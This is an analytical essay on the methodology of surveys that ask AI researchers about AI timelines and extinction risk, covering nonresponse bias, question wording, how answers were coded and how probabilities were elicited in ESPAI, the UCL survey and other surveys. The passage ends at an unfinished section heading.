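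To attract people without a special interest, the team offered $50 for a questionnaire that took a median of 16 minutes. In an earlier pilot with two random groups, each with 5% of the addresses, the group offered payment answered at a substantially higher rate. Payment probably reduced the share of enthusiasts among respondents. It may have worked less well on highly paid researchers, and people in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Comparing the two pilot groups' answers would have been a small test for bias, but the team soon offered the money to the unpaid group too.

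In 2023, about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. These figures rule out the possibility that many sceptics quit halfway and left the extinction questions to people who were worried. The evidence is weaker for 2022, when only 73% finished. Grace also argues that if many people had avoided the survey because of its subject, many others would have quit when they discovered it. That inference is reasonable but not strong, because people who have started a paid questionnaire have a reason to continue that people deleting an email do not.

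Another 492 people opened the 2023 survey and answered nothing. They could see up to three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned extinction, so some may have left for Dietterich's reasons. Even if all 492 would have put the risk at 10% or below, counting them would lower the 47% to 40%. But more than 15,000 people with working addresses never opened the survey, and neither this limit nor the completion rate is evidence about their views.

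To learn about the people who did not answer, the team looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Besides the gaps in industry and citations, they found that women were 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and that people in Asia were 84% as likely to answer as people on the list overall. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but made up only about a tenth of the list. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than the others, and gave extinction or disempowerment a median chance of 10%, compared with 5% among North Americans and Europeans. More answers from Asia would therefore have made the results more alarming, which is the opposite of what the critics suspected.

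This comparison is the most informative of ESPAI's checks, but it is limited because most of the traits the team looked up had no statistically significant association with respondents' views on when such machines would arrive or how good or bad their effects would be. A gap in one of those traits would therefore do little to bias the results, but a close match is also weak evidence that those who did not answer hold similar views. Two professors of the same age, sex, country and citation count can hold opposite opinions about AI risk, and if only one of them answered the survey, the comparison would not detect the difference.

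The check on logos is weaker. In 2022 Grace sent some invitations with no logo and others with combinations of logos, including those of Oxford, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. All the combinations had response rates between 8% and 9% before reminders. Grace says this was not a careful experiment, because she changed other parts of the email at the same time. A logo could also attract worried people and repel sceptics in about equal numbers, which would leave the response rate unchanged.

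Grace relies most on the respondents who had thought little about the subject, whose median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment matches that of the whole sample. Such people are unlikely to have joined out of concern about AI risk, so an excess of worried people cannot explain the 5% median. But the argument leaves open whether too few dismissive people answered. People who dismiss the subject may never have thought much about it, and may also be quick to delete an email about the future of AI.

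The median can also hide large differences between groups, because so many respondents answer exactly 5%. Between 2022 and 2023, the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the average probability fell from 14% to 9%, yet the median stayed at 5%. Still, a moderate difference in response rates could put the true median below 5%. Of those who responded, 57.8% gave at least 5%, but if they were 1.4 times as likely to respond as the others, the true share would be under half. Response rates did differ by about that much between men and women and between academia and industry.

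The finding that a sizeable minority of AI authors see a serious risk of catastrophe is hard to attribute to non-response, because those who answered would have to differ greatly from those who did not for a small true share to show up as 47%. The finding that a majority give catastrophe at least a 5% chance is much less secure. The UCL survey provides less evidence about non-response. Its team paid nobody and acknowledges that some self-selection is likely, but does not estimate how much.

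### Going after the people who did not answer

The direct way to learn what non-respondents think is to get some of them to respond. Müller and Bostrom tried this after their survey of four groups. They pressed 28 people who had not replied, and three (about 11%) answered, compared with 31% in the original survey. Three answers are too few to show what the rest thought. Even if all three had been firm sceptics, sceptics could still have made up only about three in ten of the people pressed, and the 25 who still did not answer might have differed from the three who did.

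Asking people why they declined has also produced little evidence. In 2024 Grace added a link for this purpose to ESPAI's invitation. Of the tens of thousands of people invited, 12 used it. Two of them objected to the consequences of such research, one because it might support the case for slowing AI down, and the other because it draws attention away from "systemic problems". Grace thinks it possible, though unlikely, that 10% of non-respondents declined for such reasons. If so, and if all of them saw little risk, the 47% would fall to 43%. But two out of 12 is consistent with a share anywhere from 2% to nearly half, and the few who explained their refusal may not be typical of those who declined.

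A survey's response rate does not reliably indicate its nonresponse bias. *The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias* (Groves and Peytcheva, 2008) collected 59 studies designed to measure this bias and, according to the National Academies' summary, found very little correlation between the two. *Issues Facing the Field* (Groves, Brick and colleagues, 2008) noted that the bias also varies considerably between estimates from the same survey. In ESPAI, people's views on when a robot will fold laundry as well as a shop assistant seem unlikely to affect whether they respond, but the questions about extinction are much more vulnerable to this bias. A 15% response rate is still riskier than a 60% one, because it allows a far larger error if people's opinions are related to their willingness to respond.

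A stronger test would spend extra money and effort on a random subsample of the people who had not answered after the ordinary reminders. The team would then give their answers extra weight so that they represent all the non-respondents. AAPOR describes such two-phase designs. In the *FAQ*, Grace suggests a related test, which is to pay some respondents much more than $50 and estimate the effect.

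The ESPAI team could draw 400 of the 15,681 non-respondents at random and offer each $500, with a personal letter and a phone call. Suppose 240 accept, at a cost of $120,000, which is close to what ESPAI spent on its $50 payments. If 35% of them put the risk above 10%, the estimate for the whole list is 15% of 47% plus 85% of 35%, or about 37%. The share of the list whose views are unknown would fall from 85% to the 34% represented by people who refused the $500. Without assumptions about their views, the possible range would narrow from 7–92% to roughly 25–59%, before allowing for chance error in a sample of 240. A cheaper version would ask the subsample only two or three questions, since a busy person may agree to two minutes more readily than to sixteen.

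Randomly assigning different payments from the start would also show whether opinion varies with the amount offered. If three times as many people answer for $500 as for $50 and their average level of worry is the same, reluctance to answer probably has little to do with opinion, at least among people whom money can persuade. If average worry falls as the payment rises, the ordinary survey overstates how worried experts are.

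Payment is unlikely to persuade someone who refuses on principle, and $500 may mean little to a senior engineer at an AI company. If the $500 group did give lower probabilities, the team would also have to find out whether its members were less worried about AI or had just typed a small number to finish the survey. Olson, Feng and Witt (2008), in *When do nonresponse follow-ups improve or reduce data quality?*, wrote that researchers had wondered for at least four decades whether people recruited with extraordinary effort give worse answers, and still did not know.

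## Wording the questions so that answers mean what they seem to

Even a survey that gets answers from a fair cross-section of its field can mislead, because respondents may understand a question differently from the people who quote the result. Researchers can't detect this from the answers alone, but they can by asking the same question in different words. A careful reader can also detect it by comparing the question with the headline.

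### Every task and every occupation

The ESPAI team asked each respondent one of two questions, chosen at random, about when AI will outdo people at everything. One was about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was about "full automation of labour" (FAOL), which arrives when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that machines could do any of them better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", and to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

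An occupation consists largely of tasks, so machines that do every task better than people should also be able to do every job. A former AI Impacts employee adds, in *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, that Katja Grace originally meant "task" to include a whole occupation, counted as one complicated task. On that reading HLMI could not come before FAOL, yet respondents put HLMI about seventy years earlier.

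Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, then averaged the curves to get the dates in the table. Half the FAOL respondents gave probabilities for set years, the latest only 50 years ahead, so the 2116 date depends partly on extrapolation. The gap does not depend on extrapolation, since *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) finds the same gap in the raw 2023 answers.

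| | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation (FAOL) |
|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance, 2016 survey | 2061 | 2136 |
| Year with a 50% chance, 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |
| Year with a 50% chance, 2023 survey | 2047 | 2116 |
| Median answer in 2023: years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Median answer in 2023: chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

The team assigned the questions at random, HLMI to 1,714 people and FAOL to 774, so differences between the two groups cannot explain a gap this large. The gap is about five times the 13-year fall in the HLMI date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what accounts for it.

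One possible explanation for the gap between the HLMI and FAOL answers is that only the HLMI question was preceded by an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". People who answered about FAOL could allow for wars and collapses, but they would have had to expect an extraordinary amount of disruption to produce the gap. In Adamczewski's figures, the average chance of automation within ten years was 18% for all tasks and 6% for all occupations. Even if a disruption ruled out automation altogether, it would take a two-thirds chance of one within ten years to bring 18% down to 6%. Most respondents also probably didn't read closely enough to notice that the instruction was missing.

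The preceding questions are a more likely explanation. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated and estimated a date for that too. Someone who has just answered sixty years for that occupation can hardly give a shorter time for all occupations. The HLMI group had instead estimated dates for four tasks drawn from a list of 39, which included folding laundry and writing a high-school history essay, and they may have taken these as typical of "every task". If so, the FAOL date of 2116 could be the more considered answer, because "every" ought to make people think of the hard cases. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* proposes using the existing survey data to check whether people who happened to draw hard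 tasks gave later dates for HLMI than people who drew easy ones.

The order of the questions is unlikely to be the full explanation, though. Respondents' combined dates for surgeons and AI researchers were later than for any of the 39 tasks, including solving a famous open problem in mathematics, which was itself dated later than HLMI. As a group, then, they expected machines to do every task better than people before machines could do an AI researcher's job. The word "occupation" seems to lead people to give late dates even when the question is about a single occupation.

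That points to how people understand the words "task" and "job". A "task" may suggest something narrow and well specified, whereas a job also includes vague, unwritten responsibilities. Some respondents may think of tasks as mental work and of jobs as including physical work. Others may have answered about adoption despite the instruction, since "full automation of labour" sounds like something that happens to an economy. When the ESPAI team tested the questions beforehand, the last two misreadings seemed possible. Taken literally, each implies a strange future. If physical work is the obstacle, robotics will need another half-century or more to match the human hand, even with help from machines that outthink everyone. If adoption is the obstacle, employers will spend decades hiring people to do jobs that machines do better for less. Some researchers may believe one of these things, but I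 would guess that most had not thought through what their answers implied.

So neither date is simply "when experts expect human-level AI". Adamczewski found that the HLMI result has had far wider coverage than the FAOL result, so most readers have seen 2047 but not 2116. The later date is less stable, having moved 28 years in one direction and 48 in the other across three surveys. These shifts are a reason to distrust its exact value, but they don't justify leaving it out.

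A shared label can cause the opposite problem by making different questions look the same. Müller and Bostrom also used the term "high-level machine intelligence", but for a much lower bar, matching a typical human in most professions. Their respondents' median date was 2040, while ESPAI's date in 2016 was 2061. The two surveys used different definitions and asked different people, so the two-decade gap doesn't show that experts became more cautious in the roughly three years between them.

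### What worries researchers most

The sharpest public disagreement over surveys of AI researchers is about how many of them fear a catastrophe. In the UCL survey, 3.4% of the people who answered "What one thing most worries you about AI?" named existential risk. In the 2023 ESPAI, 58% of respondents said there was at least a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome such as human extinction.

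The same person can give both answers. Suppose a researcher is nearly certain that AI will spread false information and sees a 5% chance that it will end human control of the world. Asked what worries them most, they may well write "misinformation", and asked for the probability that AI will end human control, they will write 5%. The UCL survey asked about what does worry people, and a harm that is already happening can worry someone more than a larger one that probably never will, even if a 5% chance of extinction arguably ought to outweigh any amount of misinformation.

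There is good evidence that many researchers combine these views. Among ESPAI respondents who thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Grace and colleagues also showed 1,345 respondents a list of eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. False information came first, with 86% calling it a substantial or extreme concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion at 79%. A powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were "not set right" came seventh. When ESPAI's respondents were asked how concerned people should be, they ordered the dangers much as the UCL respondents did.

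The two surveys also differ in how they prompt people. An open question records what comes to mind unaided, while a closed one gives people something to react to. The UCL survey shows the effect, because it asked the same respondents both ways. When they could choose several possible negative effects from a list, they most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. When they had to write down a single worry in their own words, only 4.0% of replies concerned privacy and 1.1% concerned training data. These low percentages don't show that researchers think the misuse of personal data is unimportant, and the 3.4% for existential risk should be read with the same caution.

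The survey shows that existential risk is seldom a researcher's greatest worry, which leaves open whether it is their second greatest or no worry at all. O'Donovan and colleagues nevertheless present the 3.4% as a corrective to the focus on speculative, long-term risks in discussions of AI safety, and as a sign that researchers see AI as a "normal technology". Karanam, a member of their team, goes further in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*, a conclusion the survey does not support.

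Grace and colleagues make a similar leap in the other direction when they write that concern about existential risk is "widely held within the AI research community", based on the probabilities that respondents gave. A person can assign a probability to a danger without worrying about it. ESPAI's list of eleven scenarios is closer to a measure of concern, though Grace and colleagues note that a high rating might mean either that a scenario is especially likely or that it would be especially disastrous.

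O'Donovan and colleagues object that ESPAI's emphasis on probabilities "doesn't allow for alternative framings of risk or concern". The list of eleven, to which respondents could add their own, is a fair answer to that objection. In the AI Impacts *FAQ*, Grace criticizes the UCL survey's response rate and the way the team chose and excluded people, but not its open question. She partly agrees with the survey's finding, remarking that AI researchers commonly seem more concerned about issues other than extinction.

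### How coding produced the 3%

The 3.4% also depends on how the UCL team sorted the replies. One researcher drew up 65 categories, or codes, from a tenth of them. After discussion, the team reduced these to 51 and applied them to all 3,718 replies, giving each reply up to three. Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories. The paper gives no figure for how often a second coder would have agreed.

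One code was "Existential risk", with the example "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction". Another was "Alignment and control", the worry that AI systems will not act on human values or stay under human control, which covered 4.0% of replies. In most arguments about AI and extinction, loss of control causes the extinction, so a reply about one could easily be about the other too. If no reply carried both codes, the two together would cover 7.4% of replies, slightly more than the effect on jobs, which came fourth in the published table. If they overlapped completely, the total would be 4.0%. The team could work out the exact figure from its data, but readers can't work it out from the published percentages, which add up to about 137% because replies with several codes are counted more than once.

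Three smaller codes are also relevant. ESPAI's questions grouped permanent disempowerment with extinction, and the UCL team coded disempowerment separately (1.0%). The team also had codes for "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "safety" (1.6%). The example reply for "safety" was "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety". All five codes add up to at most 12.0%, which would be the largest category in the table, ahead of malicious use at 10.6%.

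That total is too high an estimate of existential worry, because the example for "alignment and control" is about making high-stakes decisions with AI that may not share our interests, which need not involve a catastrophe. But O'Donovan and colleagues merge malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use into one group, which appears in nearly 25% of replies, and compare it with existential risk alone. If they merge codes on one side, they should also merge them on the other, and compare the 25% with a figure between 4% and 12%.

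The 25% is also hard to interpret because, as Karanam notes, few of the people who wrote about misuse said what use they had in mind. The team would probably have put someone who feared that terrorists would design a virus with AI under malicious use, although ESPAI would count a virus that killed everyone as extinction. The main finding, that most researchers' greatest worry lies elsewhere, still holds, but the familiar "only 3%" reflects how finely the team divided the subject as well as what researchers wrote.

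### Questions that cover more than one thing

ESPAI's extinction questions combine extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Grace explains in the AI Impacts *FAQ* that the team wanted to include any future that is effectively the end of humanity. As a result, nobody can tell how much of a respondent's 5% was for extinction. Grace suspects the share was low, because some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their written comments, and she adds that the word "extinction" may bring to mind different causes from "disempowerment".

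The question about long-run effects is looser still. Respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist and divide 100% among five outcomes, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Because this gives an example without defining the category, one person might count a permanent worldwide dictatorship as extremely bad, while another might count only the death of everyone.

Grace and colleagues observe that this question and the extinction questions got similar answers. As the table shows, this is weak evidence that people mostly had extinction or disempowerment in mind. All the figures are from 2023, and each extinction question went to a different random group.

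| What respondents gave the chance of | Median | Share giving a high chance |
|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 47% above 10% |
| The same, "within the next 100 years" | 5% | 41% above 10% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it | 10% | 51% above 10% |
| An "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" effect of HLMI | 5% | 38% at 10% or more |

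The question about "extremely bad" outcomes should have drawn the highest probabilities, because it used the broadest description and assumed that HLMI would exist, but it drew the lowest. The likely reason is the format, since people who have to divide 100% among five outcomes have less to assign to any one of them. The question about control had a median twice as high as the question about AI advances in general, even though an inability to control AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, and so cannot be a more likely cause than all the ways combined. The difference between 47% and 51% could be chance, but the medians were also 5% and 10% in 2022. Naming a specific cause seems to have made extinction easier to imagine, which led respondents to rate it as more probable.

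These inconsistencies are small compared with the seventy-year gap between HLMI and FAOL, and they don't change the rough size of the answers, but they do make fine comparisons unreliable. If a later survey switched from the first wording to the third and found that the median had doubled, the increase would not be evidence that researchers had become more worried.

Public reports of survey results also tend to drop parts of a compound question. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* opened by reporting a 5% chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". This leaves out disempowerment and so assigns the whole 5% to extinction. It also adds loss of control, which comes from the question whose median was 10%. A survey team can prevent the first error by asking for the combined probability and then adding one question about how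 much of it is for extinction alone.

### Words left undefined

Other questions leave respondents to decide what a key term means. In the UCL survey, 51% agreed with the statement that AGI is inevitable, but O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that the answers will depend on what people take "AGI" to mean. The word "inevitable" is just as open to interpretation. Someone who expects AGI in three years and someone who expects it in three centuries can both agree, while someone who thinks AGI is feasible may disagree because governments could prohibit it.

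Leaving a contested term undefined can be reasonable. If researchers attach different meanings to AGI, a definition makes them answer about the survey team's concept instead of their own, and ESPAI's experience shows that careful definitions do not guarantee a common understanding. The UCL item also seems to measure something real, probably a general attitude towards the idea of AGI. Those who called AGI inevitable were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as a worry (5% compared with 1%), and much less likely to name hype (2% compared with 10%). But the item does not show that half the field expects any particular machine to exist.

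Even an everyday word like "plausible" can leave respondents to decide for themselves how likely an outcome must be to qualify. In the survey of language researchers by Michael and colleagues, 36% agreed it was "plausible" that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. A person who puts the chance at 5% could reasonably agree or disagree. The 36% therefore neither conflicts with nor confirms the larger share of ESPAI respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more.

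### A forecast of votes reported as a probability

Sometimes the question is clear enough but the report describes a different one. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of the same group of people. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported the first three rounds, with a panel of 339 experts. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. According to the first version of the report, the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would be closest to the rapid scenario and a 28% chance for the slow one.

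The panel forecast vote shares, not those probabilities. The question was what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, pick each scenario as the best match. A forecast vote share can be very different from a probability. For example, a pollster may expect a candidate to get 55% of the vote and be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

Suppose an expert thinks the chance of rapid progress is *p*. If it happens, a share *a* of the panel will recognise it as rapid, and if it does not, a share *b* will call it rapid anyway. The vote share that the expert should expect is

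$$\text{expected share} = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a probability of *p*, and expects a share *a* of the panel to recognise it if it happens and a share *b* to see it if it doesn't. The share of the panel that the expert expects to report rapid progress equals *p* for every value of *p* only if *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, meaning the panel is sure to be unanimous and right. If *a* is 90% and *b* is 10%, an answer of 23% implies that *p* is about 16%. If *b* is 20% instead, the same answer implies that *p* is about 4%.

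Readers pointed this out, and by December 2025 the institute had corrected the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording matches the question, but it doesn't show how respondents understood it. The scenarios ran to several pages, and at least one panellist has said that they gave a probability by mistake. The researchers who wrote the question had themselves described it as a question about probability, so some respondents surely read it that way too. The 23% is then a mixture of forecasts of panellists' choices and probabilities, in unknown proportions.

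The institute asked in this roundabout way because it wants to score its panel's forecasts. In 2030 people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count votes. Its researchers also point out that this was one of many questions and that their main findings rest on several others. Both points are fair, but a question that is easy to score may still be a poor guide to what people believe, and this question came closest to asking experts how fast AI will advance overall.

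Respondents also had no way to say that they expected less progress than the slow scenario, which already included household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. Someone who expected almost no progress would have had to treat "slow" as the best match. But the original report described the slow scenario as a plateau "at close-to-current levels", so its account of the 28% also differed from what respondents had read.

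The institute could have avoided the confusion over votes by asking each expert for the probability of each scenario and, separately, for the share of the panel that would choose it. The language researchers' survey asked for both, and its results on scaling show how much a field's beliefs can differ from its forecast of them.

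## Asking for probabilities and dates

A single year is a poor answer to when something will happen because it leaves out how sure the respondent is. Of two people who both answer "2045", one may be nearly certain and the other guessing. Survey teams therefore ask for several points on a curve that shows how likely the event is to have happened by each future date. They can name the years and ask for probabilities (a fixed-years question) or name the probabilities and ask for years (a fixed-probabilities question). Someone with a settled view should produce the same curve either way, but ESPAI respondents who were asked the fixed-years question produced very different curves from those who were asked the fixed-probabilities question.

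### One event at two distances

In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent to one of two question forms and used that form throughout the questionnaire. For HLMI, 837 people answered the fixed-years form, estimating its chance within 10, 20 and 40 years, and 875 answered the fixed-probabilities form, estimating how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The average of the curves fitted to each group's answers reached a 50% chance after 34 years (2057) for the fixed-years group and after 17 years (2040) for the fixed-probabilities group. The published date of 2047 comes from merging the two groups.

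The conflict already appears in the raw answers, which Adamczewski tabulated. For each group, the table lists the median answers as chances of HLMI by particular years. The first group supplied the years, and the second supplied the percentages.

| Chance of HLMI | Fixed-probabilities group | Fixed-years group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 10 years |
| 30% | Not asked | 20 years |
| 50% | 20 years | 40 years |
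| 90% | 50 years | Not reached within 40 years |

Half of the fixed-probabilities group gave HLMI at least a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. If the fixed-years group held the same beliefs, about half of its members should have done the same, but their median answer for 20 years was 30%. Random assignment makes it very unlikely that the groups' beliefs differed this much. The fixed-years question produced waits twice as long at 10% and at 50%, the two probabilities where the columns can be compared.

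The size of the gap varies by milestone. For the automation of retail sales, half of the fixed-years group gave a chance of 50% or less by 2043, while only about 15% of the other group thought the chance would reach 50% that late. For the automation of every occupation (FAOL), the medians are close where they overlap, with a 10% chance after 40 years in one group and after 50 in the other. The gap has had the same direction in every ESPAI that Grace and colleagues report, from 2016 to 2023. Comparisons over time are safer than the dates themselves, since even the later 2023 figure of 34 years is shorter than the 2022 figure of 37 years, which combines the two forms.

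This pattern did not appear in a survey on another subject. In May 2024, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system will exist that can perceive and feel from its own point of view. When the question fixed the dates, the researchers' median probabilities were 1% by 2024, 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. When it fixed the probabilities, their median years were 2030 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2100 for 90%. After fitting curves to the answers, the team found no significant difference between the two forms of the question (p = 0.88).

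That result shows that the doubling in ESPAI is not a constant one could correct for. It is weaker evidence that the form made no difference, because the survey offered no date between 2034 and 2100, and ESPAI's two groups disagree most clearly 20 to 40 years ahead. The raw answers also conflict at the far end. Researchers gave a 70% chance by 2100 in one form and a 90% chance by 2100 in the other. The public gave a 90% chance by 2075 in one form but only a 60% chance by 2100 in the other.

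The design may have caused the conflict at the far end, because people who got the fixed-probabilities form could not answer "never". In a separate question, the median member of the public gave a 25% chance that no AI system will ever have subjective experience. Someone who believes that cannot truthfully name a year by which an AI system is 90% likely to have it. ESPAI respondents could answer "never", so the lack of that option cannot explain the gap in ESPAI's results.

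### Why the form might change the answer

One possible cause is anchoring, the tendency of unsure people to start from a number they are shown and adjust too little. If ESPAI's respondents took the years listed in the question as the range of sensible answers, the fixed-years form should give later dates for events they expect soon and earlier dates for events they expect in a century. The HLMI result fits this prediction, but the FAOL result does not. The fixed-probabilities group gave FAOL an even chance of happening within 70 years, well beyond the 50 years listed in the fixed-years form, yet the fixed-years form did not give an earlier date.

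The percentages may be the stronger anchor. A question that asks for the year of a 90% chance implies that the event will become 90% likely at some point, which could lead doubters who would otherwise have given a low probability to name a date. If so, the fixed-probabilities form should produce earlier dates for every milestone, near or far, as it did in ESPAI. A survey team could test this by asking half of the fixed-probabilities group about 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half about 1%, 10% and 50%. If respondents anchor on the percentages, the second half should give later dates for 10% and 50%.

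A tendency to avoid extreme answers should have a different effect, making fixed-years probabilities too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones. A straight line between the fixed-probabilities medians for HLMI implies a chance of about 23% within 10 years and 77% within 40, while the fixed-years group gave 10% and 50%. The 40-year answer is closer to the middle of the scale, but the 10-year answer is further from it, so this tendency cannot be the main cause of the difference in ESPAI. It fits the researchers' answers in the subjective experience survey better. The same calculation there implies 18% for 2034, and the fixed-date group gave 25%. For 2100, the group gave 70% instead of 90%, though the missing "never" option may account for that.

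Many people may also have no probability curve in mind. A respondent who thinks "twenty years or so" can answer 20 years for the 50% chance and pick the other two years around it. If asked instead for the chance within 20 years, the same person has to turn "or so" into a percentage, and could reasonably write 30% or 60%. If this explains the gap, it should be smaller among people who are used to working with probabilities or had already thought about the date.

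Even people who know a subject well can find it hard to give probabilities. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes cancer specialists who felt uncomfortable marking probabilities on a line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1. When the researchers asked them to imagine a hundred patients with certain characteristics instead, some kinds of patient were so rare that the doctors could hardly picture them.

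Some evidence suggests that fixed probabilities are better for measuring forecasting skill. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), 1,147 people forecast quantities such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble. Their accuracy in the first and last surveys correlated at 0.58 when the questions fixed the probabilities, and at 0.26 when they fixed ranges of values. A reliable score helps to identify good forecasters, but it does not show which form of question comes closer to what a person believes about HLMI. Some people also gave answers that were out of order when the probabilities were fixed, which suggested that they had not understood the task.

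### What people mean by 50% and by 5%

"Fifty-fifty" can mean that two outcomes are equally likely, as with a coin, or that the speaker has no idea. Dreksler and colleagues asked how likely it is that we could tell whether an AI system had subjective experience. The average answer among the researchers surveyed was 55%, which Dreksler and colleagues interpret as a sign of uncertainty because it is close to 50%. The respondents may well have been unsure, but someone can also be confident that the chance is about even. The same ambiguity affects an ESPAI question about the argument that AI could speed up technological progress more than tenfold. The median respondent gave the argument an "even chance" of being broadly correct, but someone who had never considered it might have chosen the same answer.

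This ambiguity also affects the dates. The fixed-years group's median for HLMI within 40 years was exactly 50%, so the 34-year figure may partly reflect answers from people who did not know. The ambiguity can also distort averages of small probabilities. If one respondent in twenty would have said 5% to the extinction question but answers 50% to mean "no idea", the average rises by more than two percentage points while the median hardly moves. A single follow-up question, asking everyone who answers 50% whether they meant even odds or "no idea", would resolve the ambiguity.

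Rounding also distorts survey results. It exaggerated the gap between ESPAI's median estimates of extinction risk, which were 5% for AI advances in general and 10% for an inability to control AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI Impacts Survey* that almost nobody answers 7%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half of respondents say 10% or more. That share was 47% for the first question and 51% for the second, so a difference of four percentage points doubled the median. The averages were much closer, at 16% and 19%. Mowshowitz puts the real median at about 8%. That is a reasonable guess if people round to the nearest familiar number, but some may use 5% to mean "small".

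### Answers that break the rules of probability

The chance that something has happened can only stay the same or rise as time passes, but some ESPAI respondents gave a lower chance for a later date, such as 60% within 10 years and 30% within 20. Grace and colleagues removed these and other unusable answers from the timing questions.

| Reason for removing the answer | 2023 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
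| The chance fell over time | 555 answers, 206 people | 92 answers, 38 people |
| The probabilities added up to 100, and the person's chances fell over time on another question | 117 answers, 67 people | 27 answers, 16 people |
| Incomplete | 568 answers, 185 people | 79 answers, 36 people |
| No numerical year | 95 answers | 15 answers |
| No numerical probability | 21 answers | 6 answers |
| All answers checked | 17,793 answers, 2,752 people | 5,218 answers, 711 people |

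In 2023, about one person in thirteen gave at least one impossible answer of the first kind. (The paper gives the number of such people as 206 in one place and 196 in another.) These answers made up only 3% of the total, so removing them cannot have changed the results much.

Some people whose answers added up to 100 seem to have divided 100% among the periods, when the question asked for running totals. This mistake is harder to catch because the answers can still rise over time, as running totals should. Suppose someone expects a 20% chance of HLMI in the first ten years, another 30% in the next ten, and the remaining 50% in the twenty after that. If they enter 20, 30 and 50, the team would record a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years, although the person meant a 50% chance within 20 years.

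The mistake makes dates later only in the fixed-years form, so it could contribute to the gap between the forms. It would have to be very common to double the median wait on its own, and it probably was not, given how few answers were impossible. The ESPAI data are public, so anyone can count how many rising answers add up to exactly 100. Some will do so by coincidence, but if far more add up to 100 than to 95 or 105, the difference would be hard to explain without the mistake.

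### Chances of one in millions

Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that millions of people learned in September 2026 that AI researchers put the odds of a catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. These figures would mean much less if the same researchers would have said "one in a million" when asked in another way. A survey of the public found something close to this.

Alongside the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100. Their median was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% (1 in 50) for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the researchers showed people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities, including tails on a coin flip (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Participants then filled in the X in "a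 1-in-X chance". The medians were 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The median for AI was 600,000 times lower than in the first survey.

The follow-up changed both the examples and the answer format, so it does not show which mattered. The examples may have worked as anchors, since several were extremely rare events. They may also have reminded people how small a probability can be, which a percentage box does not do. A survey could separate the two effects by showing the examples to a random half of respondents and, within each half, asking some for a percentage and others for "1 in X". It could also replace the rare examples with common ones, such as rolling a five on a die.

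Neither percentages nor "1 in X" is clearly the better format. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that percentages are awkward below 1%, where they need decimals, and that people misread "1 in X" because they think a larger X means a larger risk. A respondent who thinks extinction is more likely than death by lightning has to enter a number below 300,000, and some may have entered a larger one by mistake.

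People are also inconsistent about tiny chances, whatever the question format. The Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023) write in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible but give it too much weight when asked to think about it. If so, the 2% could be too high because the survey drew attention to extinction, and the 1 in 30 million could still be too low.

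### Whether the same could happen with experts

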